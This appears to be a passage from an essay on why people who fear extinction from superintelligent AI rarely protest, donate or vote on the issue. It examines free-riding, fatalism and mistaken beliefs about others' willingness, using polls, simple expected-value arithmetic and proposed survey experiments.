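The one-in-a-billion figure is an assumption. If each of the 400 people who marched in San Francisco in July 2026 had lowered the risk by that much, the whole march would have lowered it by one in 2.5 million. Nobody can check whether a march does that much, or any good at all. A protest that annoys the public might do harm.

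Self-interest is also too narrow a description of most people. Suppose the marcher cares about each stranger only a millionth as much as she cares about herself. There are so many strangers that the protest is now worth

8,200,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 × $0.01 = $82

That is enough to justify spending a Saturday afternoon at a protest. Free-riding is therefore a complete excuse only for someone who cares about strangers even less than this, or who thinks the effect of her protest is much smaller than one in a billion.

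The same arithmetic makes the resignations from AI companies more impressive. Kokotajlo risked $2 million by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. If he valued his life at $10 million, the refusal would have had to lower the chance of extinction by 20 percentage points to be worth it for his own safety alone. No single employee could expect that, so he must have acted for other people's sake or for his conscience's.

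Free-riding can explain why worried people don't march. It is a weaker explanation for why they don't name AI when a pollster asks about the biggest issues, since naming it takes no extra time or money. Free-riding alone therefore can't explain the 25% in The Argument's poll who expected extinction but ranked other issues higher.

If free-riding is the main obstacle, people should be much more generous when a rule binds everyone. A hypothetical programme might lower the risk by 1 in 10,000 if all 270 million American adults paid $300 each. Each of them would get $1,000 worth of safety for $300, but someone who paid alone would get less than a thousandth of a cent's worth. The same person could therefore sensibly vote for a $300 tax and refuse to donate a dollar. A survey that found strong support for the tax but few donations would fit this explanation, while one that found little support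 for either would count against it.

The votes on data centres fit the free-riding explanation to some extent. Far more people voted against data centres than have ever marched against AI, and a local ban binds the whole town. But the harm was also local, so we can't tell whether people voted for a ban because it would bind everyone or because the harm was close to home. A state ballot measure against training superintelligence would help distinguish these reasons, since it would bind everyone in the state without protecting any town's water supply or electricity bills.

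Doing nothing to prevent extinction can be rational for a selfish person, even though the result can be terrible for everyone. Persuading people that the danger is real would not help, because they may already be convinced. They would need laws, or agreements in which each side acts only if the others do.

### Believing that nobody can stop it

Some people think that even if everyone acted together, they would fail. Theusch, the truck driver, said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." In September, Live Science asked its readers whether AI should be allowed to become superintelligent. Of the 1,787 who answered, 46% wanted development to stop now and another 30% wanted to delay it until there were proper safeguards. Yet Live Science's *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'* reports that most of those who left comments thought it was already too late, and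 that one was thankful to be too old to see the results.

This is weak evidence about the public, because the readers chose to take part and those who commented may differ from those who only voted. Axios also sees "fatalism" about AI among young Americans, but the word is its description of their mood, not an answer they gave.

Distrust of politicians could have a similar effect. About four in ten Americans trust neither party on AI, according to the Los Angeles Times. A voter who wants superintelligence banned but thinks neither party would ban it has no reason to choose between them on that issue. She might leave AI off her list of voting issues even though it frightens her badly. This could account for some of the 25%, including people who have thought hard about the danger.

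Pollsters could test whether fatalism is the obstacle by asking people first whether an international halt could work, and then what they would give up for one. If it is, those who think a halt could work should be willing to give up much more than those who don't. Researchers could also describe a treaty with inspections to half of the respondents and see whether their answers differ from the other half's. If people who accepted that the treaty would work still offered nothing, fatalism would not be the obstacle.

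Enjoying the time that is left makes more sense than giving things up to stop superintelligence only if a person is nearly certain that the attempt would fail. If removing a 5% risk is worth $500,000 to each person, an attempt with a 1% chance of success is still worth $5,000 to each, provided that everyone shares in paying for it. Fatalism can also be self-fulfilling, since a pause that 48% of Americans favour will not happen if most of them assume it can't and so never ask a candidate about it.

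### Guesses about what other people would do

A person may think that a joint effort would work but doubt that others would join it. Climate change is the best comparison, because it too is a danger that nobody can reduce much alone. In a global survey, Andre and colleagues (2024) found that 69% of people would give 1% of their income to fight climate change, but that people guessed far fewer of their fellow citizens would. If many people contribute only when they expect others to, such an underestimate could hold back an effort that most of them support.

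The same reasoning applies to AI. People who would accept slower medical progress or a higher tax if everyone else did might refuse because they think few others are willing. Telling them how many others are willing would then be an easy way to change their behaviour.

The 69% of people who said they would give 1% of their income to fight climate change cannot be taken as an estimate of how many would do so to prevent extinction from superintelligence. Climate change had been in the news for decades by the time of the survey, and many people had lived through floods or heatwaves that they blamed on it. Far fewer people may also actually give the money than said they would.

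It is not clear that people make the same mistake about AI. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey, Americans overestimated how many others thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, whereas the climate survey's respondents underestimated other people's generosity. People could make both mistakes about AI, since someone may think her neighbours are frightened but unwilling to pay.

Every tonne of carbon dioxide that a household avoids emitting reduces the harm from climate change a little, whatever other households do. A household can't reduce the danger from superintelligence in this way, and if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, one developer who carries on could undo everyone else's restraint, so cooperation on AI would have to be more complete. It would also have to include far fewer parties, since only a handful of companies and governments can train the most advanced models, while billions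 of people burn fuel.

An experiment could test whether people's guesses about what others think affect what they will give up. Researchers could tell half of a sample that 55% of Americans think slowing AI development would be a good thing, then offer everyone $20 to keep or donate to work on AI safety. If those who heard the figure gave more, doubts about whether others agreed had partly held people back. If both halves gave the same amount, either those doubts probably matter less than the climate survey would suggest, or participants saw no point in donating $20.

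Refusing to contribute because others won't is reasonable when a small contribution achieves nothing by itself, but it is a mistake when the belief about others is wrong and easy to check. A conditional promise removes the risk of misjudging others, because someone who pledges to give money only if a million others do loses nothing if too few join. The organizers of the July march in San Francisco wanted the AI companies to make this kind of promise.
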